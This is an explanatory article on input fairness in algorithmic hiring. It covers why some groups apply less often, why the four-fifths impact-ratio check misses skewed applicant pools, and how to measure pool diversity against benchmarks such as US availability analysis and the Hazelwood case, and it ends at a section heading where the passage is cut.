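# Input fairness in algorithmic hiring: measuring and countering the underrepresentation of groups among applicants

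## What is input fairness, and what do the usual fairness checks miss?

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to automate or assist employers' decisions in finding, assessing and recruiting people. Researchers and regulators worry that such software can disadvantage protected groups, which are defined by traits such as sex, ethnicity, age or disability on which the law forbids discrimination. The usual check compares how different groups of applicants for a job fared. Input fairness concerns who is in the applicant pool, and whether some groups are scarce in it because of barriers they faced before applying. For example, the advert may never have reached them, or they may have given up on the application form.

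A hiring process can pass the usual check and still do badly on input fairness. Understanding how requires knowing where software is used in hiring and what the check computes.

### Where software acts in hiring

*Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025), a multidisciplinary survey, divides hiring into four stages. Sourcing supplies the employer with a pool of candidates. Software at this stage drafts and places job adverts, recommends vacancies to job seekers, and ranks profiles when a recruiter searches a database. Screening then reduces the pool to a number that staff can consider properly. The tools range from questionnaires about, for example, whether the applicant has a driving licence, to chatbots, games that score soft skills, and recorded video interviews rated by a model. At the selection stage, staff interview the remaining candidates,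 and software may run background checks or estimate how likely a candidate is to accept a given salary. Evaluation covers performance tracking, promotion and dismissal after the hire. It is part of the pipeline because its records are used to build the models that source and screen later candidates, which are often trained to predict, for example, how long an employee will stay.

The boundaries between hiring stages are loose. A program that scores CVs against a job description can serve sourcing or screening, and *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring*, an older policy brief from the US think tank Brookings, treats interviewing as a separate stage and ends the process at the hire. The boundary between sourcing and the later stages matters most for input fairness, because the applicant pool forms during sourcing. The pool can also include people who haven't applied. When a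 recruiter searches a database, for example, the system considers people who may never have heard of the vacancy.

There is no single figure for how widely employers use these tools, but the volumes are large. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026), in *Co-designing for Compliance*, worked with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. Their data for the first half of 2024 covered 1.78 million applications for 8,429 job offers, or about 211 per offer, which is more than most recruiters could read carefully.

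Some employers make automated hiring decisions without checking them for bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to more than 30 employers for a report that it announced in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). According to a summary on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026), many employers did not realise that they were making automated decisions and so had no bias monitoring in place. The problems with the usual check described below therefore apply only to employers that run one.

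### The four-fifths rule and the case of ten men and two women

The usual check starts from the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the employer or the software selects. If the employer selects 50 of 100 male applicants, the men's selection rate is 50%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If the employer selects 35 of 100 female applicants in the same round, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.7.

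In the United States, guidelines from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, give a rule of thumb for reading that number. A ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests that the procedure puts the group at a legally relevant disadvantage. So a result of 35 women would fail and 45 would pass. The rule does not settle a case, since courts look at more than the number. The ratio is easy to read and requires no judgement about who was qualified. Fabris and colleagues found it popular with companies for that reason, and also because it looks on the surface like a target backed by law.

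Selection-rate checks can miss a group's underrepresentation among applicants because they count only the people who applied. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a study of what job seekers on the Reddit forum r/jobs consider unfair, gives an example in its first version, from January 2025. Ten men and two women apply for a job, and the employer hires five of the men and one of the women. Both selection rates are 50%, so the impact ratio is 1 and the employer passes with the best possible score, although women are only a sixth of the applicants and a sixth of the hires.

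Suppose ten men and ten equally qualified women would have applied for six jobs, but a badly designed form drove away eight of the women at random. If all twenty had applied, an even-handed employer would on average have hired three men and three women, and the ratio of their selection rates would have been 1. With the eight women gone, it hires five men and one woman on average. The ratio is still 1 because the selection rate has risen from 30% to 50% for both groups, so the check does not detect that women have lost two of the three jobs they would have had on average.

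From this, He and colleagues concluded that an employer whose outcome measures look fine has no incentive to examine the rest of the system, including the parts that produced a pool of ten men and two women. They proposed also measuring input fairness, by analysing the composition of the applicant pool.

The check can even give employers an incentive not to broaden their applicant pool. Suppose the same employer advertises more widely to correct its lopsided pool and attracts eight more women, most of them newer to the trade. The six places now go to four men and two women. Women's share of the hires has doubled from a sixth to a third, but their selection rate is 2 in 10 against the men's 4 in 10, so the impact ratio is 0.5 and the employer fails. This example doesn't show how often real employers hold back from outreach for this reason, but there is some evidence that companies design their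 tools to meet the ratio. Brookings, drawing on a study of 18 vendors' public statements, reported that many made sure their assessments never produced a disparity in selection rates.

In the later version of the job-seeker study, He and colleagues justify the proposal differently. They argue that some people never apply because the application interface does not accommodate them, for example when a form's list of universities omits theirs. Measuring the pool would then help to expose problems with the interface. This argument is stronger than the numerical one because a pool of ten men and two women shows that women are scarce but not why, whereas an employer or its vendor can find and fix a form that shuts people out.

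### Input, output and outcome

The idea has since been implemented in software. FINDHR (Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation) was a European research project that ran from November 2022 to January 2026, according to *Project “FINDHR”* (2022, since updated), a page by AlgorithmWatch, one of the participating organisations. The project's open-source code library includes tools for measuring fairness at three levels, and the 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes what each level includes.

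Input fairness is fairness in the make-up of the applicant pool, before any algorithm scores or ranks it. Output fairness concerns what the algorithm produces, such as scores and positions in a ranking. Outcome fairness concerns whom the employer shortlists, interviews or hires. Output and outcome can differ because a recruiter decides which of the ranked applicants to pursue. The recruiter can skip over the women in a balanced ranking or correct a skewed one.

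The example of the ten men and two women can illustrate all three levels. Suppose the software ranked the women third and ninth, and the employer hired the top six.

| Level | Measure | What it computes | Women's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pool diversity | The group's share of the pool | 2 of 12, about 17% |
| Output | Group exposure | The group's share of recruiters' attention, with higher ranks weighted more | About 16% |
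| Output | Skew in the top six | The group's share of the top six minus its share of the pool | 0 |
| Outcome | Demographic parity | The share of the group's applicants who get the job | 50%, the same as men |
| Outcome | Equal opportunity | The same share, among qualified applicants only | Depends on who was qualified |

(The exposure figure uses a common discount, in which the attention paid to rank *r* is proportional to 1/log₂(*r* + 1).)

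The output and outcome measures all come out even or nearly so, apart from equal opportunity, which needs a judgement about qualifications. They have to, because each uses the pool as its baseline. Women's 16% of the attention looks fair against their 17% of the pool, and the skew measure subtracts the pool share. Only the first row shows that there were two women, and it does not show that two is too few. If women hold 17% of the relevant qualifications in the area, we would expect a pool that is 17% women. Judging pool diversity therefore requires a benchmark, the share expected from some comparison population, and choosing that population is a separate problem.

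The three levels are a fairly new way to sort fairness measures. Fabris and colleagues use five other categories, based on a systematic review of the research. Their outcome fairness compares how often groups get the result they want, and covers both the output and outcome levels above. Accuracy fairness compares how often the system errs for each group. Impact fairness covers later effects, such as those on salaries, while process fairness mostly concerns how much the data reveal about protected traits. Representational fairness concerns stereotypes, such as "masculine" wording in a job advert, rather than which groups are represented among applicants. Of the 21 measures they tabulate, 13 fall under outcome fairness, and none of the five categories is for the make-up of the applicant pool.

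Some of the usual measures come close to measuring input fairness. Auditors of online adverts often cannot see who was eligible to receive an advert, so they compute each group's share of the people who received it. This measures pool diversity one step earlier, but the survey classes it as outcome fairness because seeing the advert is the favourable result. Another measure compares a group's share of the top ranks with a "desired" share, which could in principle come from outside the pool. When LinkedIn used this approach in its recruiter search, it took the desired share from the pool itself, using the gender mix of the job seekers who met the recruiter's requirements.

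The gap seems to lie in the literature rather than in the surveyors' awareness of the problem. Fabris and colleagues recommend attention to vulnerable groups' "representation among applicants" as well as to acceptance rates, but they had no established family of measures to cite.

### Applicants and training data

Engineers may also take "input fairness" to mean that a model's training data should represent all groups well. This is a separate problem from a skewed applicant pool, although the two have similar symptoms and people easily confuse them.

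Training data are records of past applicants or employees, often with a label such as "hired" or "performed well". Brookings gives the case of an employer that has never hired from a historically Black college. A model trained on this employer's records has no examples on which to base predictions about graduates of these colleges. Overall accuracy can hide this problem, because a model that is always right about 95% of people and always wrong about the other 5% is still 95% accurate.

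An employer or vendor can fix either problem without fixing the other. A common fix for training data is balanced sampling. One version discards records until each group is equally represented among the successes and among the failures. In the example above, this would keep one hired man, one rejected man and the two women, and discard the other eight men. The training set would then be balanced, but only two women would have applied. Conversely, an employer might attract an even pool through outreach, then screen it with a vendor's model trained on other companies' unbalanced records.

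Input fairness covers underrepresentation both among applicants and in the data used to build a hiring model, but different people need to fix these problems in different ways. If too few people from a group apply, the remedy is to find out what kept them away and remove it, which is mostly a job for the employer and the platforms that carry its adverts. If the dataset has too few records from a group, whoever builds the model can sometimes gather more from people already in the labour market, whether or not they want this particular job.

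Over time the problems reinforce each other, because today's applicants become tomorrow's training data. Fabris and colleagues describe how this can happen on job platforms. Job seekers from minority groups get worse service, so they use the platform less and leave fewer records, which makes the service even worse.

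## Why do some groups apply less often?

To apply for a job, a person must have the qualifications the employer expects, hear about the vacancy, decide that applying is worth the trouble, and complete the form. A group can lose more people than others at any of these steps, even if no individual is prejudiced. This is called structural bias, meaning disadvantage built into institutions, labour markets and systems.

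Small losses matter because they multiply. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women could do a job, and that at each of the four steps women get through at 85% of the men's rate. Since 0.85⁴ is about 0.52, roughly half as many women as men apply, and women make up about a third of the pool. The employer cannot tell from the pool whether half the women were lost at one step or a few at each.

Fabris and colleagues use an invented job seeker, JS, to illustrate how such problems combine. JS is a woman with children and a migration background who wants to work in hospitality. She lacks the catering degree that recruiters search for, knows few people in the local industry, has a difficult commute by public transport, and filled in her online profile in a hurry.

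### Holding the expected qualifications

Women and men tend to work in different industries, and so do members of different ethnic groups. Women and ethnic minorities also hold fewer senior posts. Employers treat experience as a main sign of suitability, so this occupational segregation limits who looks qualified for a vacancy.

Yarger, Payton and Neupane, in *Algorithmic Equity in the Hiring of Underrepresented IT Job Candidates*, cite a 2018 figure of 24% for women's share of technical jobs in the United States. They also describe the 2017 Tech Leavers survey of 2,006 US adults who had left a technology-related job in the previous three years. Its researchers concluded that unfair treatment encourages women and people of colour to leave, and each departure from the industry leaves later employers with fewer experienced people to recruit. But the survey covered only leavers, so it cannot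 show that they had experienced more unfair treatment than the people who stayed.

Requiring credentials can exclude people who have the skills for a job. According to Fabris and colleagues, recruiters who search a database tend to focus on specific degrees, certificates and keywords, so they miss capable candidates with unusual histories. Periods without formal work also count against candidates, which particularly hurts women because they do more caregiving. If a job really requires a catering degree, JS's problem began in education, and a single hotel can do little about it. If the job doesn't require one, the hotel created the problem with its own search filter and could remove the filter.

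### Hearing about the vacancy

Many people hear about vacancies from someone they know, and an employee's referral can help a candidate through screening. People tend to know others like themselves, so a mostly male workforce will probably refer mostly men. Software can make this worse. Fabris and colleagues cite research on a professional social network whose software recommended women as connections less often than men with similar success rates. Automated advert delivery can also skew who sees a vacancy, even when the employer has not targeted anyone.

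Some vacancies are never made public. Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, examined recruitment at a manufacturer with about 2,000 staff and at a school of a Swiss university with about 150. They adapted their method from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could cause an accident. They first mapped each hiring process with help from human resources staff. Two analysts separately marked the points on the maps where unfair treatment might arise, then agreed on a joint list.

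Of the 29 hazards listed, 15 at the manufacturer and 14 at the school, 13 arise before, or instead of, an open application round. The manufacturer advertises a job only if it finds no suitable internal candidate, so outsiders cannot apply for some jobs. The school may appoint student assistants directly. At both organisations, the analysts also worried that the choice of recruitment channels would make some groups less likely to see a vacancy, and that someone might write a job description around a preferred candidate.

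The analysts found these hazards plausible, but nobody measured their effect on who applied. The analysts also often spotted different hazards, and each list includes eight that only one of them had spotted at first. The manager responsible for human resources at the manufacturer accepted most of its list as realistic, while the school's two human resources staff more often replied that existing rules already controlled the risk. Still, the analysts found the same kinds of access problems in two very different organisations, which suggests that these problems are common.

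### Judging that it is worth applying

In a simple model, a person applies if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance they think they have of getting the job, *v* is what the job is worth to them, and *c* is the burden of applying, in time, effort and discouragement.

Discrimination lowers *p*. Yarger and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis by Quillian and colleagues of 28 US field experiments that compared how employers responded to matched candidates from different ethnic groups. Since 1989, white candidates had received on average 36% more callbacks than African Americans and 24% more than Latino candidates. At that rate, a Black candidate has to send 136 applications to get as many callbacks as a white candidate gets from 100. A Black job seeker who knows this has reason to skip vacancies that a white job seeker with the same CV would apply for.

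The experiments measured how employers behave, so they cannot show whether job seekers respond by applying less. There is some evidence that job seekers respond in other ways. Yarger and colleagues also describe research on "resume whitening", in which African American job seekers hide or play down racial cues in their applications because they expect discrimination.

The most direct evidence that bad experiences reduce later applications comes from executive recruitment. Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017), in *Leaning Out*, showed that women are less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that has rejected them before. Their data covered more than 10,000 executives from a UK recruitment firm, according to a summary in the online magazine Bustle. They attribute the difference to women being a minority in senior roles, so that a rejection makes a woman doubt whether she belongs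 there. This doubt leads her to give more weight than a man would to fair treatment and to see the treatment she received as less fair.

When members of one group are less likely to reapply after a rejection, that group's share of the pool can shrink even if the employer selects evenly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the employer hires ten of each, for an impact ratio of 1. If half of the rejected men would try again but only a third of the rejected women, the employer can expect 45 men and 30 women to return. Women would then make up 40% of the returning applicants, although the usual check, the impact ratio, showed no disparity.

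It is less clear how far the finding extends beyond executives. The explanation depends on women being a minority, so we would expect a weaker effect in jobs that many women hold. Consistent with this, the economists Chakraborty and Serra cite studies in which negative feedback discouraged women more in male-dominated fields or on tasks associated with men. In an article in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, a researcher named Yang similarly says that women who know about bias in science and engineering are more likely to change how they look for work after a rejection.

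Hiring software could spread the effect. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the vendor algorithms Bommasani and colleagues studied had a significant adverse impact on Black and Asian applicants. When many employers use one vendor, the same people may be rejected repeatedly. If rejection discourages them as it discourages women executives, the algorithms also shrink later applicant pools, but that is a conjecture.

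Distance raises *c*. Fabris and colleagues report that women search for work within a smaller area than men, perhaps because they do more of the housework and childcare, and that people with a migration background are less likely to own a car. Discrimination has also influenced where ethnic minorities live and which areas have good public transport, so the same workplace can be harder to reach for some groups than for others. Advert wording and long lists of requirements can also discourage people from applying by suggesting that they would not fit in or be hired.

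### Completing the form

Some people decide to apply but cannot complete the application. Forms with incomplete lists of universities can shut out people who studied in poorer countries. A timed video interview may give someone with a speech impairment too little time to answer. Models that rate such recordings can also misjudge disabled people, for example by marking down short answers or a lack of eye contact. Fabris and colleagues warn that inaccessible systems discourage disabled people from applying at all.

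People shut out by an application form do not appear in the records that researchers usually analyse, so the FINDHR project asked job seekers directly. Its April 2026 report draws on group sessions and surveys with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in Albania, Bulgaria, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands and Serbia, according to *Participatory Action Research in Europe around Algorithmic Tools in Hiring Processes* (2026), an announcement by WIDE+, the feminist network that coordinated the research. The report's subtitle, *Keywords Over Character*, summarises the job seekers' complaint. In a summary of the project's interviews, the University of Amsterdam (2026) describes applicants who felt powerless after receiving only automated rejections, often outside working hours, despite strong qualifications and repeated applications.

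WIDE+'s *Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025) describes Greek sessions with job seekers who included migrants, refugees, Roma, homeless people, former prisoners and people aged 56 to 65. These job seekers strongly preferred to deal with recruiters face to face, and stressed that vulnerable people need human help to complete an AI-assisted application. The professionals who took part also preferred to meet in person.

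FINDHR chose participants who were at risk and had no comparison group, so its research explains how an online process can stop someone from applying, but not how many applications it prevents or whether it stops some groups more often. Larger surveys can measure how often people drop out, but they explain less about why. In a survey by the hiring-software company Greenhouse, 38% of 2,950 active job seekers had walked away from a hiring process because it included an AI interview, but that figure alone does not show which groups left.

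### What job seekers on r/jobs find unfair

The idea of measuring input fairness came partly from a large body of complaints. He et al. collected 388,108 posts made on r/jobs from 2019 to 2023 and kept 216,441 after discarding those marked as deleted or removed.

Few of these posts concerned fairness, so the researchers trained a model to find the relevant ones. Two of them labelled 1,000 posts by hand, half drawn at random and half from posts containing words such as "biased" or "unfair". A post counted if it concerned the fairness of hiring procedures, their results, how people treated the applicant, or the information the applicant received. They labelled the first 100 posts separately and agreed on almost all of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1). They then trained RoBERTa, a language model, on most of the labelled posts and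 ran it on the full set. It flagged 28,567 posts, or 13.2%.

That percentage is rough. The model scored 82% on the 100 labelled posts that the researchers kept back for testing, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and missed posts. Half of the labelled posts came from a keyword search, so relevant posts were probably more common among them than in the whole forum, and false alarms were probably more frequent when the model ran on everything. This matters little for the list of complaints, because the researchers read the posts they used and discarded the misclassified ones. They coded 870 posts, grouped the codes into themes, and then checked another 100 posts, which produced no new codes.

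The complaints fall under four themes:

- **Discrimination over personal attributes**, including some that the law often does not protect, such as appearance, family situation and location.
- **Improper interpretation of qualifications**, for example when recruiters hold employment gaps or a foreign degree against someone.
- **Power imbalance**, as when companies stop replying or reject people without a reason.
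- **Interaction bias**, in which applicants believe that how they dealt with the hiring system or the recruiter affected the result. Examples are applying by email instead of through a website, the design of a CV, the timing of an interview, and opting out of an AI evaluation.

He and colleagues classify technical faults, such as the missing universities, as interaction bias. They start from these faults when they argue that the applicant pool should be measured.

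The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a small part of the theme, since most of the complaints under interaction bias come from people who did apply and think someone then judged them unfairly. The posts also record perceptions: He and colleagues note that posters typically could not offer direct evidence, and either assumed in advance that recruiters would penalise them or afterwards blamed a rejection on some misstep.

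Perceptions still matter because people decide whether to apply based on *p* as they see it, so someone who expects a penalty may stay away whether or not the expectation is correct. But He and colleagues did not measure how many posters had stayed away. Nearly half of Reddit's users are in the US, and the researchers caution that the forum may underrepresent low-income, blue-collar and older job seekers. Its posts are also poor evidence about people who never heard about a job.

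### Free choice or barrier?

An employer could object that a gap in applications reflects free choice. If fewer women than men want a particular job, a mostly male pool is not a sign of unfairness, and an employer that tries to balance it is pressing people to apply for work they do not want. In the model above, this employer is arguing that groups differ in *v*, the value of the job to them, whereas barriers act on *p* and *c*.

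Fabris and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They list several factors, including willingness to commute, as "individual preferences", but argue that these apparent choices follow recurrent patterns linked to protected traits. Someone who makes the objection can accept this and reply that most preferences have social causes and we usually respect them anyway. A better test is whether people would apply if the suspected barrier were gone.

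Comparing equally qualified people helps explain why some groups apply less often, because it rules out differences in qualifications. Chicago Booth Review's *To Close the Competition Gender Gap, Tell Women About It* (2025) describes work by Erika Kirgios and colleagues, who argue that women are less likely than equally qualified men to compete for high-status roles. This comparison doesn't separate barriers from preferences, because the women might expect worse treatment or might just want the roles less.

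Experiments are more informative. Kirgios and colleagues found that telling women about this gap motivated them to try for such roles. A settled lack of interest would not easily explain this, but the finding does not prove that a barrier had held the women back. The researchers think the message may work through stereotype reactance, the urge to defy a stereotype, and such a message could also push someone towards a job she would not enjoy.

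The women in Brands and Fernandez-Mateo's comparison had already been candidates for a job with the employer that rejected them, so the gap is unlikely to mean that they never wanted such work. Celeste Jalbert's research brief on the paper attributes the problem to employers' recruiting behaviour, which does not signal a welcoming culture. The finding is more mixed, because the women chose not to return, but did so in response to how the employer had treated them. Women might also be less inclined than men to compete repeatedly, although this would not explain why negative feedback discourages them more in male-dominated fields.

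These methods work poorly for choices that people made long before the vacancy, such as what to study, and for circumstances that last for years. If a job seeker ignores a vacancy at a hotel across the city, the hotel's records would be the same whether she prefers to work near home or has no bus that would get her back before the nursery closes. A new bus route would help researchers separate these explanations, because they could check whether people along it began applying to employers further away. Even then, a parent may prefer to collect her children herself because nobody else can, and application data do not include that reason.

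## How is underrepresentation among applicants measured, and compared with what?

For a group *g*, He and colleagues write pool diversity, the group's share of the applicant pool, as

PD(*g*) = applicants in group *g* / all applicants.

For the women in the pool of ten men and two women, this is about 17%, which is hard to interpret without a benchmark, B(*g*), the expected share. Research on hiring algorithms gives little help in choosing a benchmark. *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024) surveys many fairness metrics, but none of them measures the make-up of the applicant pool. The most detailed methods come from US employment law, where courts and regulators have spent decades comparing workforces with the people available to join them.

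### Measuring the shortfall

Suppose the benchmark is 40% women. The representation ratio, PD/B, is then 0.167/0.40, or 0.42, so women are present at 42% of the expected level. The difference, PD − B, is −23 percentage points. The ratio is usually more informative, because a gap of a given size matters more for a small group. In *Davis v. City of Dallas* (1980), a federal district court in Texas objected to treating a gap between 97% and 90% like one between 14% and 7%. Both gaps are seven points, but the ratios are 0.93 and 0.5.

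The representation ratio understates the gap between women's and men's application rates. Suppose that 60 qualified men and 40 qualified women live nearby. Ten of the men applied (17%) and two of the women (5%), so women applied at 0.3 times the men's rate. The representation ratio is higher, at 0.42, because it uses women's share of all applicants, and that total is smaller when fewer women apply.

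Neither the ratio nor the difference takes account of chance. A standard test does so by treating the pool as *N* random draws from a population in which the group's share is B. The expected number from the group is *N*·B, and the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is √(*N*·B·(1 − B)). If *n* applicants actually come from the group, then

z = (*n* − *N*·B) / √(*N*·B·(1 − B))

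is the number of standard deviations between the actual and the expected figure. By convention, a z beyond about ±2 makes chance an unlikely explanation.

For the pool of 12, the expected number of women is 4.8 and the standard deviation is 1.7, so z is about −1.65. The formula is rough for such a small pool, but an exact calculation gives a similar answer, with two or fewer women appearing by chance about 8% of the time. If 20 of 120 applicants are women, the ratio is still 0.42, but z is about −5.2, and a shortfall that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million pools.

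Applicants are not independent draws, because friends tell each other about jobs and one person may post an advert in a group chat full of people like themselves. Pools therefore vary more than the formula assumes, and a z just beyond 2 is weaker evidence than it looks. Even a very large z shows only that the pool differs from the benchmark, not why it differs or whether the benchmark was right.

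### How many applicants a check needs

Rearranging the formula gives the smallest pool in which a given shortfall reaches a z of −1.96, the usual cut-off:

*N* = 3.84·B·(1 − B) / (PD − B)².

| Benchmark | Applicants needed if the ratio is 0.8 | Applicants needed if the ratio is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 145 | 23 |
| 10% | 865 | 140 |
| 3% | 3,100 | 500 |

These figures are minimums. If a group applies at the ratio shown, about half the pools of that size will miss the cut-off by chance, and an employer that wants an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall needs roughly twice as many applicants. The average pool on InfoJobs, the job platform that He and colleagues worked with, has 211 applications. That is enough to detect that a group with a 10% benchmark has applied at half the expected level, but not enough for a group with a 3% benchmark.

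Monitoring systems can show this uncertainty by printing a confidence interval beside each figure. He and colleagues suggest the formula

*p* ± 1.96·√(*p*·(1 − *p*) / *n*),

where *p* is the metric and *n* is the number of people in the group concerned. This suits a selection rate, whose denominator is the group's own applicants. It does not suit pool diversity, whose denominator is everyone in the pool whose group is known. Take a pool of 400 people, 20 of them disabled, and a benchmark of 10%. With 400 as the sample size, the interval for the 5% share runs from 2.9% to 7.1%, so the shortfall is clear. With 20, it runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, and an employer would dismiss a halving of the expected number as noise. The mistake widens the interval by a factor of 1/√PD, which is about 1.6 for a group that makes up 40% of the pool and 4.5 for one that makes up 5%. The smallest groups would be the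 least likely to trigger a warning.

In very small pools this kind of interval fails even with the right sample size. For two women among 12 applicants, it runs from −4%, which is impossible, to 38%, which wrongly rules out a benchmark of 40%. He and colleagues mention the Wilson interval as an alternative for small samples, and here it runs from about 5% to 45%. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) recommends a standard test for large groups and a Bayesian estimate for small ones. The paper deals with gaps in selection rates, but the approach also applies to shares of applicants. If we first assume that every share of women is equally likely, the Bayesian interval for this pool also runs from about 5% to 45%.

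### One job, two verdicts

The InfoJobs monitoring dashboard by He and colleagues compares each job offer with averages from the platform. In their worked example, women make up 39.39% of the applicants for one offer. The average is 35.09% for similar job titles and 43.30% for the whole platform. The representation ratio is 1.12 against similar titles and 0.91 against the platform, so women are overrepresented by the first comparison and underrepresented by the second.

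He and colleagues describe the offer as close to the platform average and "significantly higher" than the average for similar titles. The two gaps are almost the same size, 3.9 points below the platform average and 4.3 points above the average for similar titles, and in a small pool neither would be strong evidence of a real difference. The smallest pool that gives 39.39% is 33 applicants, 13 of them women. With that pool, z is 0.5 against similar titles and −0.5 against the platform, and the confidence interval for women's share, 23% to 56%, includes both averages. At the same percentages, it would take about 470 applicants to establish that the offer attracted a higher share of women than similar jobs, and about 620 to establish that it attracted a lower share than the platform as a whole.

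Data on more applicants would settle whether the gaps are real, but not which benchmark to use. Any benchmark can hide some barriers, and can also make a pool look skewed when no group faced any.

| Benchmark | What a ratio of 1 can hide | An innocent reason for a ratio below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average for the whole platform | Barriers that keep a group off the platform or deter it from every job there | The job is unlike most others on the platform |
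| Average for the same job title | Barriers common to all employers that hire for that title | Fewer people from the group live near this employer |
| Qualified labour force in commuting range | Barriers to gaining the qualification, staying in the occupation or travelling further | Qualified members of the group are happier in their current jobs |
| General population | Barriers facing a group that is more often out of work, and so should apply more | The job needs training that fewer of the group have |

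The platform's averages are convenient because the data already exist. But they describe other applicant pools, so they cannot reveal a shortfall that all the pools share. A benchmark from outside the platform can reveal such a shortfall.

### The US availability analysis

For decades, US federal contractors above a certain size had to compare their workforces with an outside benchmark. *Affirmative Action Programs* (2000), the federal regulation that set out the method, called this benchmark "availability" and defined it as the percentage of women or minorities among all the qualified people available for a group of similar jobs. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) withdrew the rules, but their method is still the most fully worked-out way to set such a benchmark.

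A contractor sorted its jobs into groups with similar duties, pay and opportunities, then estimated two figures for each job group. The external figure was the share of women, or of minorities, among people with the required skills in the "reasonable recruitment area", the area from which the contractor usually sought workers or reasonably could. The internal figure was their share among existing staff whom the contractor could promote, transfer or train into the job. The contractor combined the two figures into a single weighted percentage. It could not draw the recruitment area in a way that had the effect of excluding women or minorities, and it had to explain its choice of area.

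The external figure often came from census data. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, quotes official guidance that points contractors to a Census Bureau tool for tabulating workers by occupation and area. The benchmark is therefore also an estimate, and the Pennsylvania Department of Labor & Industry's *Factors and Data* warns that sampling errors can be large for occupations with few workers. If the 40% benchmark for the pool of 120 came from a survey that found only 60 people in the occupation, a test that allows for chance in both samples would give a z of about −3.4 instead of −5.2.

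The U.S. Department of Labor's *Sample Affirmative Action Program (AAP)* (2018) works through the method for a fictional company. For craftworkers, the external figure is 40.2% women with a weight of 10%, and the internal figure is 44.6% with a weight of 90%. Availability is therefore 4.02% + 40.14% = 44.16%. Four of the 43 craftworkers are women, or 9.3%, so the ratio of their share to availability is 0.21. The sample sets a goal when this ratio is below 0.8, a rule of thumb like the four-fifths rule, so the company must aim for 44.16% women.

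The sample also shows why a ratio needs a statistical test. Two of the company's ten sales workers are women, against availability of 34.5%, and the company sets a goal for women in this group too. But if ten workers were drawn at random from the available pool, two or fewer would be women about 27% of the time.

The weights can matter even more than the test. Suppose the company promoted its craftworkers from its own 26 machine operatives and labourers, of whom only two (7.7%) are women. With the same weights, availability would fall from 44% to about 11%. The ratio for craftworkers would rise to 0.85 and the company would not need a goal, although the group would still include only four women.

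Availability analysis compares employees with the benchmark, so a low ratio could result from who applied or from whom the employer chose. Splitting the ratio separates the two:

share of hires / B = (PD / B) × (share of hires / PD).

In the pool of ten men and two women, one of the six people hired was a woman. The left-hand side is 0.167/0.40 = 0.42, and the right-hand side is 0.42 × 1, so the whole shortfall arose before selection. The sample programme similarly attributes the shortage of women craftworkers to a low flow of female applicants caused by inadequate recruitment.

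### Hazelwood

The best-known legal dispute over a benchmark is *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The US government sued a school district in suburban St. Louis, Missouri, alleging that it discriminated against Black teachers. In the two school years after the relevant law began to apply, the district hired 405 new teachers, 15 of whom (3.7%) were Black.

The trial court had compared the share of Black teachers in the district with the share of Black pupils, which was about 2%, and saw no problem. The Supreme Court rejected this comparison and held that the right benchmark was the share of Black people among qualified teachers in the relevant labour market. It distinguished an earlier case about truck drivers, where the general population had been a fair comparison because many people can drive a truck or learn to fairly easily.

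That left the question of which labour market was relevant. Black teachers made up 15.4% of teachers in St. Louis County and the city combined, but 5.7% in the county alone. The district argued for using the county alone because the city had a policy of trying to keep its teaching staff 50% Black. Using 15.4%, the expected number of Black hires was 62, more than six standard deviations above the actual 15. Using 5.7%, it was 23, less than two standard deviations above. The Court's rough threshold was two or three standard deviations, so the choice of area could determine whether the shortfall exceeded it.

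The gap with the county figure was also close to the threshold, since a benchmark of about 6.1% would have put it past two standard deviations. Justice Stevens, who dissented, noted that some other school districts in the county had reached 10%. With that benchmark, the expected number would be more than four standard deviations above 15. He also pointed out that a third of the district's recent hires lived in the city, so the district could plainly recruit there.

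The Court sent the case back to the trial court without choosing a figure. It asked, among other questions, how far the city's policy had changed the make-up of its staff, whether the policy had drawn away teachers who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood, and whether Black teachers in the city would prefer to work elsewhere. Census tables could not answer these questions directly, because they concern what the pool would have looked like without an outside influence.

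Hazelwood also argued that data on who had applied would be better evidence than any labour market figure, and the Court agreed that such data would be very relevant. Applicant data make sense for judging selection, but they could conceal unfair recruitment. In the early 1960s the district's recruiters had visited only predominantly white colleges, and they never seriously recruited at either of Missouri's two predominantly Black four-year colleges. If this had kept Black teachers from applying, comparing hires with applicants would have made the district look even-handed. We can't tell how much the visits mattered by the 1970s, when the district had cut back its recruiting and still received more than 2,000 applications a year.

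In a separate opinion covering both *Hazelwood* and *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), one justice accepted that the area's teachers might be a reasonable stand-in for the applicant pool. He was more doubtful about a sex discrimination claim based on how many women nationwide would fail Alabama's height and weight requirements. His caution is understandable, since the people interested in a particular job may differ from the general population. But a published height rule also deters people who know they would fail it, and data on actual applicants would leave those people out.

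### A benchmark that already contains the barrier

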